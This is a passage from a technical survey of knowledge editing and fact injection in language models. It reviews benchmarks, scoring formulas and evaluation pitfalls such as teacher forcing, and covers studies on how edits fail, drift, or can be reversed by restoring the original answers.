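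- **Memorization:** the model completes a sentence from its training text.
- **Retrieval:** it answers reworded questions about the same fact. No search system is involved, despite the name.
- **Reasoning:** it combines several new facts. One question asks which has fewer people, the country of Kimberly Gary Sutton's spouse or Virginiaopolis, and all the names in it are invented.
- **Association:** it combines new facts with ones it already held, for example to compare an invented town with Madrid.

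Xu and colleagues generated about 110,000 invented facts that follow the pattern of real ones and trained the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 on them. They compared five kinds of training text, showing each fact 20 times in every case. Plain paraphrases improved retrieval less than paraphrases in varied styles did, and the table below leaves them out. Two other kinds added questions that need one step of reasoning, one with the answer alone and one with the reasoning written out. For the reasoning and association scores in the table, the prompt contained three examples with their reasoning.

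| Training text | Memorization | Retrieval | Reasoning, 2 steps | Reasoning, 3 steps | Association, 2 steps | Association, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence repeated | 98 | 19 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Paraphrases in varied styles | 94 | 64 | 31 | 25 | 50 | 27 |
| Paraphrases and questions with answers | 92 | 66 | 34 | 32 | 42 | 32 |
| Paraphrases and questions with written reasoning | 97 | 74 | 41 | 49 | 48 | 38 |

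The first column alone would make all four methods look equally good. In the second, repetition differs from the other methods, as it did in the experiments with fictional capitals. Written reasoning helps most with three-step questions, even though the training questions have only one step. On facts it already knew, the unmodified Llama 3 scored 64 on two-step questions and 55 on three-step questions, so the best method comes fairly close to it on three-step questions.

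The reasoning and association questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25. A score of 4 therefore suggests that the model no longer answered in the required format, and scores in the high twenties may be little better than chance. Mixing in more general instruction data, which helps a model keep to a format, raised many of the scores. After training with written reasoning, more than half of the remaining errors on invented facts came from breaking the problem down wrongly rather than from a missing fact. All the results come from one model and one method, continued pre-training.

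Other tests divide the levels differently. *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, by Li and Goyal, uses direct questions about a changed fact and indirect questions that require reasoning about it. O'Neill and colleagues use five types of question, from plain recall to cases in which the fact contradicts what one would expect. In most of these studies, scores fall as the questions get further from the training sentence, so an injection result means little unless the level of the questions is reported with it.

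### Teaching a visual concept

Naming the photograph used for training is the image equivalent of memorizing a sentence, because a network could do it by linking the name to the background or the lighting. A network that has learned a concept, such as the instrument called the nadaswaram, should be able to name different makes of it in different settings. CulturalBind, the benchmark from *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026), therefore has at least two photographs for each of its 1,090 concepts, and 3,216 in all. It excludes any photograph that contains the concept's name as text.

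The table gives results for the four-billion-weight Qwen3-VL after a single change. The last two columns test links to other knowledge. In the first, the model answers a question about the concept's appearance without seeing an image. In the second, it sees the training photograph and answers a question about a fact, such as where people play the instrument at weddings.

| Method | Training photo | Another photo | Unrelated image questions | Appearance, text only | Facts, from the photo |
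|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the visual connector | 99 | 25 | 78 | 16 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 100 | 63 | 84 | 14 | 14 |
| MEND | 92 | 86 | 82 | 13 | 13 |
| GRACE | 100 | 5 | 97 | 16 | 15 |
| WISE, text-based routing | 100 | 98 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| In-context editing | 100 | 100 | 32 | 16 | 17 |

The methods perform about the same on the training photograph but differ on the second one. With GRACE, the model almost never recognizes the second photograph, because the new image rarely produces a hidden state close enough to the stored one. With WISE and in-context editing, the model recognizes nearly every new photograph but answers most unrelated questions about images worse than before. MEND best balances recognizing new photographs with preserving answers to unrelated questions.

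No method links the new label to what the model holds in text. Across the three models tested, the scores in the last two columns range from 7 to 28 percent. These are better compared with the score without any change than with 100 percent, since the smaller Qwen3-VL answered only about a third of such factual questions even when the text named the concept. Fine-tuning the visual connector should leave the text-only score where it was, at 16 percent, because the connector passes image information to the language model and text-only questions don't use it. None of the other methods raised that score noticeably. When the benchmark's creators compared individual answers about appearance before and after a change, they found 48 corrected, 61 damaged and 367 unchanged.

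One possible explanation is that the model identifies the object too late. If it recalls facts in layers before the name becomes available, an edit to the later layers can fix the name without giving access to the facts. This would not explain the text-only failures. The gap also exists before any training and does not close in larger models. GPT-5.2 could describe 91 percent of the concepts from their names but scored only 45 on naming them from photographs.

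When concepts were taught in sequence, the average score fell sharply for every method by 50 concepts. After 250, fine-tuning the last language layer had reduced the score to almost zero in both versions of Qwen3-VL. Fine-tuning the visual connector mostly caused forgetting. The smaller version scored 54 percent on the training photographs for the most recent quarter of the concepts, but 9 percent on those for the earliest quarter. WISE scored 25 to 30 percent on both groups, so it had trouble storing even recent concepts.

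### Making sure the fact was new

An injection test is valid only if the model lacked the fact beforehand. Invented facts come closest to guaranteeing this. Testers can also use real facts from after the training data ended, but these can be partly predictable. Mistral, for example, answered nearly half of the current-events questions correctly before it was given any of the articles. Such facts also stop being suitable for testing newer models, since a model trained in 2026 was probably trained on Wikipedia pages from 2023. Lee and colleagues searched OLMo-2's training text to confirm that their documents were absent, instead of relying on publication dates alone.

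In either case, the experimenter needs a pre-edit check. Supplying irrelevant information is another useful control. When Padmanabhan and colleagues put the definition of a random subject in the prompt, GPT-Neo's accuracy fell from 34 to 28 percent, so the gain from the right definition did not come merely from the extra text.

The last control measures what the model lost. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, and found that losses depended mainly on how they taught the later facts. The model correctly answered 8 to 9 percent of questions about the first fact when the training for the later ten repeated the same sentence, and 44 to 48 percent when it used varied examples. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

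A network that answers questions about a fact wrongly may still retain some of what it learned. After one network was taught twenty facts by repetition, it got every question wrong about many of the earlier ones, yet a typical one kept 69 percent of the rise in log-probability that training had given its statement. A test of forgetting should therefore record probabilities as well as answers.

### Hallucination after training on unknown facts

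New facts can also damage knowledge from pre-training. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* measured this in PaLM 2-S, a Google model, by varying how many of the facts in the training questions were unknown to it. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions that it should have been able to answer from pre-training. The following formula fits the results well:

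accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

*K* and *U* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of 40.6 percent, and learning the unknown half as well lowers it to 36.4 percent. Accuracy fell most when every training fact was unknown. On questions that the model had reliably answered before, accuracy was 96 percent if training stopped early and 56 percent if it continued until the model had learned the whole training set.

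Stopping early and removing unknown facts both prevented most of the harm. Neither is much use to a developer who wants to teach those facts, so later studies have looked for ways to add new facts while preserving what the model already knows. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies with four attributes, such as university and year of birth. When all the training examples for one attribute were unknown, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Keeping some known examples of the same attribute greatly slowed the decline. After training on unknown facts, the models attended less to the person's name in the question, which may explain why they gave answers that belonged to someone else. Training on a small amount of known material near the end restored much of that attention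 and reduced the errors.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use a different remedy. They train a model for one pass on known facts and freeze a copy of it. They then continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty when the model's predictions move away from the copy's. This is also distillation, but the teacher, the frozen copy, preserves old knowledge instead of supplying new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small Qwen2.5 model lowered accuracy on known facts outside the training set by about 15 points. With the penalty, accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

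Their experiments also point to a cause. Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts but taught almost none of the new ones, whereas training only the feed-forward layers taught the new facts but caused the full amount of forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues varied the names of the new subjects too. Teaching the network that an invented city, "Bergadena", is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and forgetting increased as they added more such names. With random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb42", there was almost no forgetting even after a million new facts.

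This is the same overlap problem described earlier for the two- and three-number layers, but in a trained language model. The choice of invented names can therefore decide the result of an injection test. Random identifiers make a method look almost harmless, but most real people and places that are new to a model have names similar to ones it has already learned.

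## Testing whether an edit took hold

The obvious test of an edit is whether the network now gives the new answer. The result depends heavily on how the tester asks and what counts as an answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined methods that succeeded about 96 percent of the time in the usual test and about 39 percent of the time when the models wrote their own answers to the same kind of question.

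### Scores that compare two answers

The standard scores for CounterFact come from Meng and colleagues. Let pᵢ be the prompt for the *i*th edit, oᵢ the original answer, oᵢ\* the new answer, and P′ the probabilities in the edited network. For *N* edits, the efficacy score (ES) and the efficacy magnitude (EM) are

ES = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[P′(oᵢ\* | pᵢ) > P′(oᵢ | pᵢ)]

EM = (1/N) Σᵢ (P′(oᵢ\* | pᵢ) − P′(oᵢ | pᵢ))

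where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. ES is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the original one, and EM is the average gap between them. The paraphrase score and paraphrase magnitude apply the same formulas to reworded prompts, while a neighbourhood score reverses the comparison for other subjects.

Suppose an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the edited network assigns a probability of 0.020 to "Rome" as the next word, 0.015 to "Paris" and 0.30 to "France". The edit counts as a success because "Rome" is more probable than "Paris". But a network that always picks the most probable word would write "France", and one that samples words by their probabilities would write "Rome" only about once in 50 attempts. The magnitude, which is the difference between the probabilities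 of "Rome" and "Paris", reveals the problem because it is only half a percentage point.

ES is not always this misleading. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the efficacy magnitude was 97.9 percentage points, so the new answer must have had an average probability of at least 97.9 percent. Results were less clear for reworded prompts. MEND's paraphrase score was 65 percent, but the average gap between the probabilities of the new and old answers was only 12 points, so some of those successes may have had a margin as small as the one for Rome.

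Answers of different lengths are harder to compare. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the widely used version of the score compares the average loss per token, not the probability of the whole answer. These two measures can rank answers differently. In the earlier example of the Empire State Building, "New York City" had a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. If "Boston" has a probability of 0.3, it is the more probable answer. But "New York City" has the lower loss per token, 0.44 compared with −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 for "Boston", because "York" and "City" are easy to predict after "New".

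Records in zsRE often have no original answer to compare with, so Meng and colleagues used accuracy instead:

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[oᵢ\* = argmaxₒ P′(o | pᵢ)]

The term argmaxₒ means the answer *o* with the highest probability. This test is stricter because the new answer must be more probable than every alternative, not just the original answer, and "Rome" would fail it.

### Teacher forcing

Accuracy also becomes ambiguous when the answer has several tokens. Many studies use teacher forcing, which began as a training technique. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester attaches the correct answer to the question and runs the network once, and the network predicts every token of the answer in that single pass. Under free generation, the network sees only the question and has to continue from its own words. If *a* is the correct answer,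 *â* is what the network produces, and *q* is the question, the two procedures are

teacher forcing: âⱼ = argmaxₜ P′(t | q, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

free generation: âⱼ = argmaxₜ P′(t | q, â₁ … âⱼ₋₁)

The usual score is the match ratio, which is the share of positions at which âⱼ = aⱼ.

One edit changes the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" to "Horacio Coppola". Suppose that this name consists of the tokens "Hor", "acio", "Copp" and "ola", and that the edited network would start with "Walter". Teacher forcing records one error, then replaces "Walter" with "Hor". The network can now easily predict "acio" and perhaps the surname too, in which case it scores 75 percent. Under free generation, it would write "Walter", continue with some other surname, and score zero. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) notes more generally that a single wrong token can change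 everything that follows.

Teacher forcing inflates scores by giving credit for partly correct answers, but it can't turn a completely wrong answer into a completely right one. If the network predicts every token correctly when given the correct preceding words, it will also generate the whole answer unaided, as long as it always picks the most probable token. This is because its input at each step is the same in both cases. Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, so anything the network would have written after "Coppola" doesn't affect the score.

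### From 96 to 39 percent

To find out how much these choices matter, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions with true answers from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They tested six methods on Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3, all with seven or eight billion weights, making one edit at a time. They edited each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly.

The average success rate of edits on QAEdit fell from 96 percent in the usual test to 39 percent in a realistic one. It also fell from 96 to 44 percent on zsRE and from 97 to 56 percent on CounterFact, so QAEdit's new questions were not the main cause. On rewordings of the QAEdit questions, the average fell from 78 to 35 percent.

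Yang and colleagues then changed the parts of the test one at a time, using Llama 3 and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row in the table below keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test with teacher forcing | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 91% |
| Free generation, cut at the length of the correct answer | 100% | 97% | 93% | 100% | 77% |
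| Another model judges whether the answer is right | 100% | 95% | 89% | 99% | 70% |
| The edited model writes until it stops by itself | 20% | 48% | 46% | 30% | 5% |
| The question comes with a task instruction | 53% | 56% | 53% | 0% | 11% |

Here, the length of the answer mattered far more than teacher forcing, to which later papers mostly attribute the inflated scores. Replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowered ROME's score by 2 points, while letting the model write until it stopped lowered it by 47. Teacher forcing made more difference when the question came with an instruction. Switching to free generation then lowered ROME's match ratio from 93 to 85 percent and WISE's from 84 to 59 percent.

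The additional text was often useless or wrong. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" repeatedly. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, another produced "April 1st", followed by the claim that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Some of this may be due more to the prompt than to the edit, because a bare question gives a model little indication of where to stop. That would explain why fine-tuning and ROME did better with an instruction. GRACE's score dropped to zero, probably because the extra words changed the hidden state too much, as new photographs did.

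### How prompt-based methods fared

Yang and colleagues tested only methods that change or add weights or stored states. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods, including some that put the new fact in the prompt. The tested models generated their answers freely, and a larger model judged whether each answer had the right meaning.

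IKE and ICE are prompt-based methods that always receive the relevant fact, which makes their task easier than it would be in practice. Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR) has to find the fact first. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to model editing, and the later benchmark uses it as a simple baseline. SCR works like retrieval-augmented generation, except that the model first decides whether the retrieved text is relevant and, if not, answers without it.

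The table gives the share of correct answers on zsRE. Llama 3.1 received all the edits in sequence before the test. The other model, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to write out its reasoning, received one edit at a time.

| Method | Llama 3.1, edited question | Llama 3.1, rewording | Reasoning model, edited question | Reasoning model, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
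| ROME | 0% | 0% | 36% | 42% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 36% | 42% |
| AlphaEdit | 69% | 56% | 43% | 24% |
| GRACE | 60% | 3% | 31% | 3% |
| WISE | 3% | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| IKE | 96% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| ICE | 75% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| SCR | 84% | 76% | 85% | 84% |

For Llama 3.1, the comparison favours the prompt-based methods, because a long series of weight changes damages a network, while adding texts to a collection does not. But SCR also did about twice as well as the best weight edit when the reasoning model received only one edit at a time. That test used 100 edits, so differences of about ten points between methods could be chance, but the gap between SCR and the weight edits is much larger. A high score for a prompt-based method mostly shows that the model can read its prompt, and IKE also gave more wrong answers to unrelated questions.

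The reasoning model's answers also show why a correct first word is not enough. After an edit that made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth, the model started with "Dagobert?" but then changed its answer to Clovis I. He et al. class this as a conflict with older knowledge, but the father in the myth is Oedipus, so the model gave neither the new answer nor the original one. After another edit, the model was supposed to place the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". It said that Hornax is the Latin name for Hercules and gave Hercules as its answer.

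Free generation has since become more common. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* uses it as a core measure, and *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) reports every score with and without it. Li and colleagues also told the model to reason step by step when they tested EtCon. EtCon's success rates on CounterFact suggest that weight editing can do better than the low scores of 2025. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2026) also reports that a localized form of fine-tuning beats other methods by large margins.

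Requiring an exact match is a simple way to grade freely generated answers, but *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* points out that it rejects correct answers that use a synonym or different formatting. A language model can judge meaning instead, but it needs clear rules for responses that give the right answer and then contradict it. Yang and colleagues found that their language-model judge agreed with human graders more closely than exact matching did.

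### Whole articles

People often ask language models for paragraphs rather than single names. Meng and colleagues scored an edited model's longer passages by comparing their word frequencies with those of reference texts about subjects for which the new answer is true. Rosati and colleagues found that such measures generally agreed poorly with human ratings. They designed a test in which the edited model writes two articles independently.

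Rosati and colleagues built pairs of prompts to test edits, 3,867 from CounterFact and 3,522 from zsRE. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one prompt asks for an article about the tower that mentions its city, country, location and architect. The other asks for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower, that mentions its city and nearby landmarks. Neither prompt states these facts. To choose the second subject, the researchers searched Wikidata for entities linked to both the tower and Paris and took the one with the most links.

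In the human study, graduate students rated articles for 12 edits. One set of articles came from the unedited Llama 2, one from Llama 2 after ROME edits, and one from people who wrote as if the edit were true. The students scored the articles from 1 to 7 on nine statements about the edit (such as whether the main article treats the new fact as true), older facts, contradictions within and between the articles, staying on topic, and natural language. The human articles generally scored highest. The unedited model scored higher than the ROME-edited model on nearly everything except consistency with the edit and staying on topic.

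The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.35 overall and 0.55 for the questions about the edit. To rate more articles, Rosati and colleagues trained a smaller model on scores from GPT-4 and checked it against the human ratings. Its scores agreed closely with the human ratings on whether the article reflected the edit (0.78) and moderately on older facts (0.45), but hardly more than chance on naturalness and internal contradictions. The table therefore leaves out those two measures and gives average ratings for Llama 2 over 300 edits, made one at a time.

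| Method | New fact, main article | New fact, related article | Older facts, main article | Older facts, related article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

ROME and MEMIT were best at getting the new fact into the main article, but the resulting articles contradicted many more of the older facts, a problem Rosati and colleagues call factual drift. Comparing the articles with individual facts using a separate classifier showed the same pattern. Rosati and colleagues single out ROME and MEMIT, but constrained fine-tuning caused almost as much drift in Llama 2 on this measure.

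An edit that changed the birthplace of the actress Jeanne Moreau to Poland also made her teacher Polish in the related article. An edit that moved the band Barren Earth to Sydney also changed its members and style of music. After another edit, an article named Nintendo as the iPod's creator and, in the next sentence, named Apple. Sometimes the model invented a new person with the same name. When an edit changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia, the main article described a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s, while the related article still described the writer.

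Some drift is legitimate, since a band based in Sydney might well have different members. As with other counterfactual swaps, the false fact doesn't determine what else should change. Contradictions within an article are easier to judge, because the two statements about the iPod can't both be true.

Short tests predicted these ratings very poorly. The rank correlation between short scores and consistency with the edit was 0.10 to 0.17, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even 0.17 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in ranks. For older facts and internal contradictions, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.05. Noise in the ratings probably lowers these figures, and so does the limited variation in short scores, since many edits pass the short tests. Still, a test that nearly every edit passes is of little use for predicting which articles will go wrong.

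### Negation and fact-checking

An edit might make a network produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up, whatever the sentence says. Liu and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with nine methods related to ROME and MEMIT. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then compared how the model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with how it completed the same sentence ending in "is not". They also edited the model with the negated sentence and tested it on the positive one.

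They made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100, to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The table shows how often Llama 3 wrote the edit's target, such as "English", after AlphaEdit. Scores in the second and fourth columns should be low. The last column comes from a different test, in which the model judges whether a statement of the new fact is true. MQuAKE is a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, and WikiData-counterfact contains swapped facts about popular subjects.

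| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Judges new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96% | 73% | 96% | 83% | 77% |
| zsRE | 94% | 88% | 94% | 87% | 71% |
| MQuAKE | 91% | 53% | 90% | 73% | 34% |
| WikiData-counterfact | 65% | 4% | 64% | 36% | 66% |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets is too broad. The word "not" made little difference on three of the datasets, but on WikiData-counterfact, Llama 3 wrote the new answer after "is not" in only 4 to 8 percent of cases, whichever method was used.

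The result fits how these methods work. The change they make at the end of the subject's name can't depend on the words that follow, so it is the same for "is" and "is not". The search for the new value uses only the affirmative sentence, so it never penalizes the new answer in the negated one. Later layers would have to account for the negation, and the edit does nothing to make them do so.

Liu and colleagues compare edits to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. In their view, both exploit "shortcuts" that change the output without changing the network's understanding. They see this as a flaw in the whole approach, because a method that looks for the smallest change that produces the desired answer doesn't need to use the meaning of the sentence.

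Their test can't establish this on its own. The tables have no results for the unedited models. If Llama 3 already completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", then "not" had no effect on the answer even before the edit, and the edit only changed which language appears. The negated sentence also has no single correct ending. A model could continue with "known", and "is not English" is a common phrase, so some of these completions may have nothing to do with the edit.

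A second analysis by Liu and colleagues partly avoids the problem of the missing answer key by comparing the probabilities of the two languages. If the edit had changed the fact, "French" would be a correct ending after "is not" and "English" would not. Yet after AlphaEdit, Llama 3 still gave the new answer the higher probability in 95 percent of CounterFact cases. Running the same test on the unedited model would help show how much of this comes from the edit.

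The correct answer in the fact-checking test is "true" instead of "English", so a model can't pass just by repeating the edited word. After AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 wrote the new answer for 86 percent of CounterFact edits but judged only 31 percent of the statements true. Llama 3 judged 77 percent true, and on WikiData-counterfact it judged statements true about as often as it produced the new answer. Llama 3's results are hard to explain if the edits affect only the output of one word.

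The scoring rule probably makes these results look worse than they are. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit but kept those it called true before and false after, so a statement the model accepted from the start could only count as a failure. But every statement in the test should get the answer "true", so a damaged model that agreed with everything would pass.

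Other studies support a milder version of the shortcut argument. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* uses the term "surface compliance" for edits that reproduce the target answer without replacing the model's existing knowledge. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single mask over the edited weights reversed more than 70 percent of ROME and MEMIT edits it had not been trained on, which suggests that these edits suppress the original answers by a shared mechanism. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) varied the prompts systematically and found that edits consistently made the models less certain, even when standard tests showed no problem. These findings are good evidence that many edits are shallow, but they don't show that every edit must be, and Liu and colleagues did not test prompt-based methods or separate memories.

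### What a sound test includes

A sound test now uses free generation and several kinds of prompt. For Darrieux's mother tongue, it could look like this:

| Part of the test | Example | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-edit check | Several wordings of the question, before the edit | "French" every time, if the edit is to count as replacing a true answer |
| Efficacy | The edit prompt, with the model writing until it stops | "English", with no contradiction afterwards |
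| New wording | "Which language did Darrieux speak first?" | "English" |
| Ordinary use | The question after a task instruction or other text | "English" |
| Fact-checking | Statements that her mother tongue is English, French or German | True, false, false |
| Negation | "Name a language that is not Darrieux's mother tongue." | Any language except English |
| Long text | An article about her early life | English as her mother tongue throughout |

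The wordings should vary the subject's name as well as the sentence, since ROME often fails when only the name changes. The negated request avoids the main weakness of "is not" because it has a clear set of correct answers. A tester should also run the whole set on the unedited model twice, once without the new fact in the prompt and once with it. The first run shows which failures predate the edit, and the second shows how well the same model does when given the fact.

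Probabilities are still useful alongside the written answers. They can show that an edit raised "Rome" from 0.1 to 20 percent without making it the most probable answer, which would help someone trying to improve the method. A tester who reports probabilities should include the new answer's probability and its rank among all answers, as well as its lead over the original answer.

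## What becomes of the old answer and how long an edit lasts

An edit can make a network give the new answer without removing the old one. This is mainly a problem when the edit overwrites a fact, because the network may have learned the old answer from thousands of sentences, and changing a few layers leaves the rest of the network as it was. If an injected fact fades, the network goes back to guessing or refusing, because its weights contain no particular competing answer.

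### Contexts that bring the original answer back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the network gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the original answer when certain text comes first. In one example, an edited Llama 3 model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", as intended. It completes the same sentence with "Joe Biden" if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

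Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of preceding text: a short Wikipedia summary about the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, and a yes-or-no question that states the original fact. They used only facts the model had answered correctly before editing, so every edit replaced a true answer. The table shows how often the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 gave the original answer after CounterFact edits.

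| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Xie and colleagues kept a test case only if the preceding text had already brought back the original answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. The table therefore shows how each method does on cases chosen to be hard, not how often edits fail in general. This selection should make ROME, MEMIT and MEND look worse, yet AlphaEdit, which was not used to choose the cases, did worst with two of the three texts. The order of the methods also depends on the model. After MEMIT edits, the original answer came back in 31 to 37 percent of cases in the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models and in 66 to 79 percent in the larger one.

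To find the cause, Xie and colleagues compared the network's hidden states with and without the preceding text. In the early layers, the text weakens the new answer in the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, but the original answer does not overtake it there. In later layers, certain attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) add the original answer to the hidden state that determines the next word. Switching off these heads in Llama 3 after ROME edits lowered the average probability of the original answer from 57 to 36 percent and raised that of the new answer from 16 to 21 percent. The heads therefore contribute, but the original answer was still more likely than the new one without them.

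Copying is another possible explanation, because all three kinds of text contain the original answer and language models readily repeat names from their prompts. A head that copied "Toronto" from the preceding text would look much the same in this analysis as one that retrieved "Toronto" from the weights. Putting a third city in the text, such as Montreal, would help to distinguish the two.

Another experiment suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. Xie and colleagues trained a small Llama model to forget chosen subjects, then searched for strings of text that made it answer questions about them again. Such strings need not contain the answer, yet heads in the later layers were also active in this experiment. Removing the components most closely tied to the answer lowered its probability from 54 to 29 percent. But the test had only 50 questions, and the model had learned to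 refuse rather than to give a different answer.

### One mask that reverses many edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All*, from May 2026, makes a stronger claim, that ROME and MEMIT leave the original facts encoded in the network. Its main tool is a table *M* of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited weights *W′*. The masked weights are

W″ = W′ ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so each zero in *M* deletes one weight. The training procedure looked for a single *M* that worked for many CounterFact edits at once. It rewarded masks that put the original answer ahead of the new one, kept the network's predictions close to those of the unedited model, and deleted no more than about a tenth of the weights. For ROME, the mask was trained on 3,000 separate edits and tested on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, training and testing each used a batch of 1,000.

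| Method | Model | Weights deleted | Original answer ahead of new one | Same top prediction as unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 | 10% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 | 9% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 8% | 70% | 60% |

These results are for edits outside the training set. Without the mask, the models ranked the original answer above the new one in at most 7 percent of cases. The ROME mask also reversed 77 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama 3.2 for ten relations that were missing from its training. Even an unedited GPT-2 XL ranks the true answer above the false one in only about 78 percent of CounterFact cases, so the mask undid nearly everything it could in that model.

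The paper concludes that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact instead of overwriting it. On this account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later attention layers pick up so much of it that the model no longer gives the original answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the new answer's score as it normally did to a true answer's. Later attention layers also contributed more, while later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. Applying the mask removed most of the increase in the attention layers' contribution. When editing was done with the mask in place, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent.

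The reversals show that the rest of the network can still produce the original answer. This is fairly predictable, because ROME adds its change to the existing weights, and anything that cancels the change brings back the original behaviour. Deleting the 30 percent of weights that an edit changed most also reversed more than 90 percent of edits, without a trained mask. The new finding is that one small set of weights can be used to reverse most edits.

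The evidence about attention is weaker, because attention's contribution to the new answer would also rise if the edit had truly replaced the stored fact. Even in an unedited network, attention has to carry what the network retrieves at the subject's name to the end of the sentence, where the network predicts the answer. After a true replacement, attention would carry the new answer in the same way.

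Several results would count against the paper's reading:

- Edits still work when the later attention layers are held to the pattern they had before the edit.
- A random mask of the same size blocks new edits about as well as the trained one. The fall to 38 percent would then show only that a damaged layer is hard to edit. As it is, more than a third of edits succeeded despite the mask, so the masked weights are not strictly necessary.
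- The original answer fails to return in free generation, even for facts that the model reliably gave before the edit. The main score only compares two answers. In Llama 3.2, the new answer had an average probability of just 0.02 percent after ROME edits, so the model would rarely have written either answer.

The study did not test AlphaEdit, MEND or fine-tuning, so its conclusion applies only to ROME and MEMIT. Xie and colleagues found that late attention layers bring back the original answer, whereas in this study they carry the new one. Both findings can be true if these layers pass on whichever answer the context favours.

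### Removing the original answer first

If the original answer survives an edit, one remedy is to weaken it while writing the new one. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, add such a step to MEMIT and to PMET, a related method. Both methods look for a change δ to a hidden state *h* that makes the new answer probable. CoME also finds the change δ′ that would make the original answer more probable, and subtracts part of it:

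z = h + δ − α(δ′ − δ″)

Here *z* is the hidden state that the edited layers should produce. δ″ is the part of δ′ that lies along the direction midway between the two changes. Jung and colleagues assume that this shared part reflects general language ability, so they leave it in place. They set α to 0.1 and subtract only the largest fifth of the entries.

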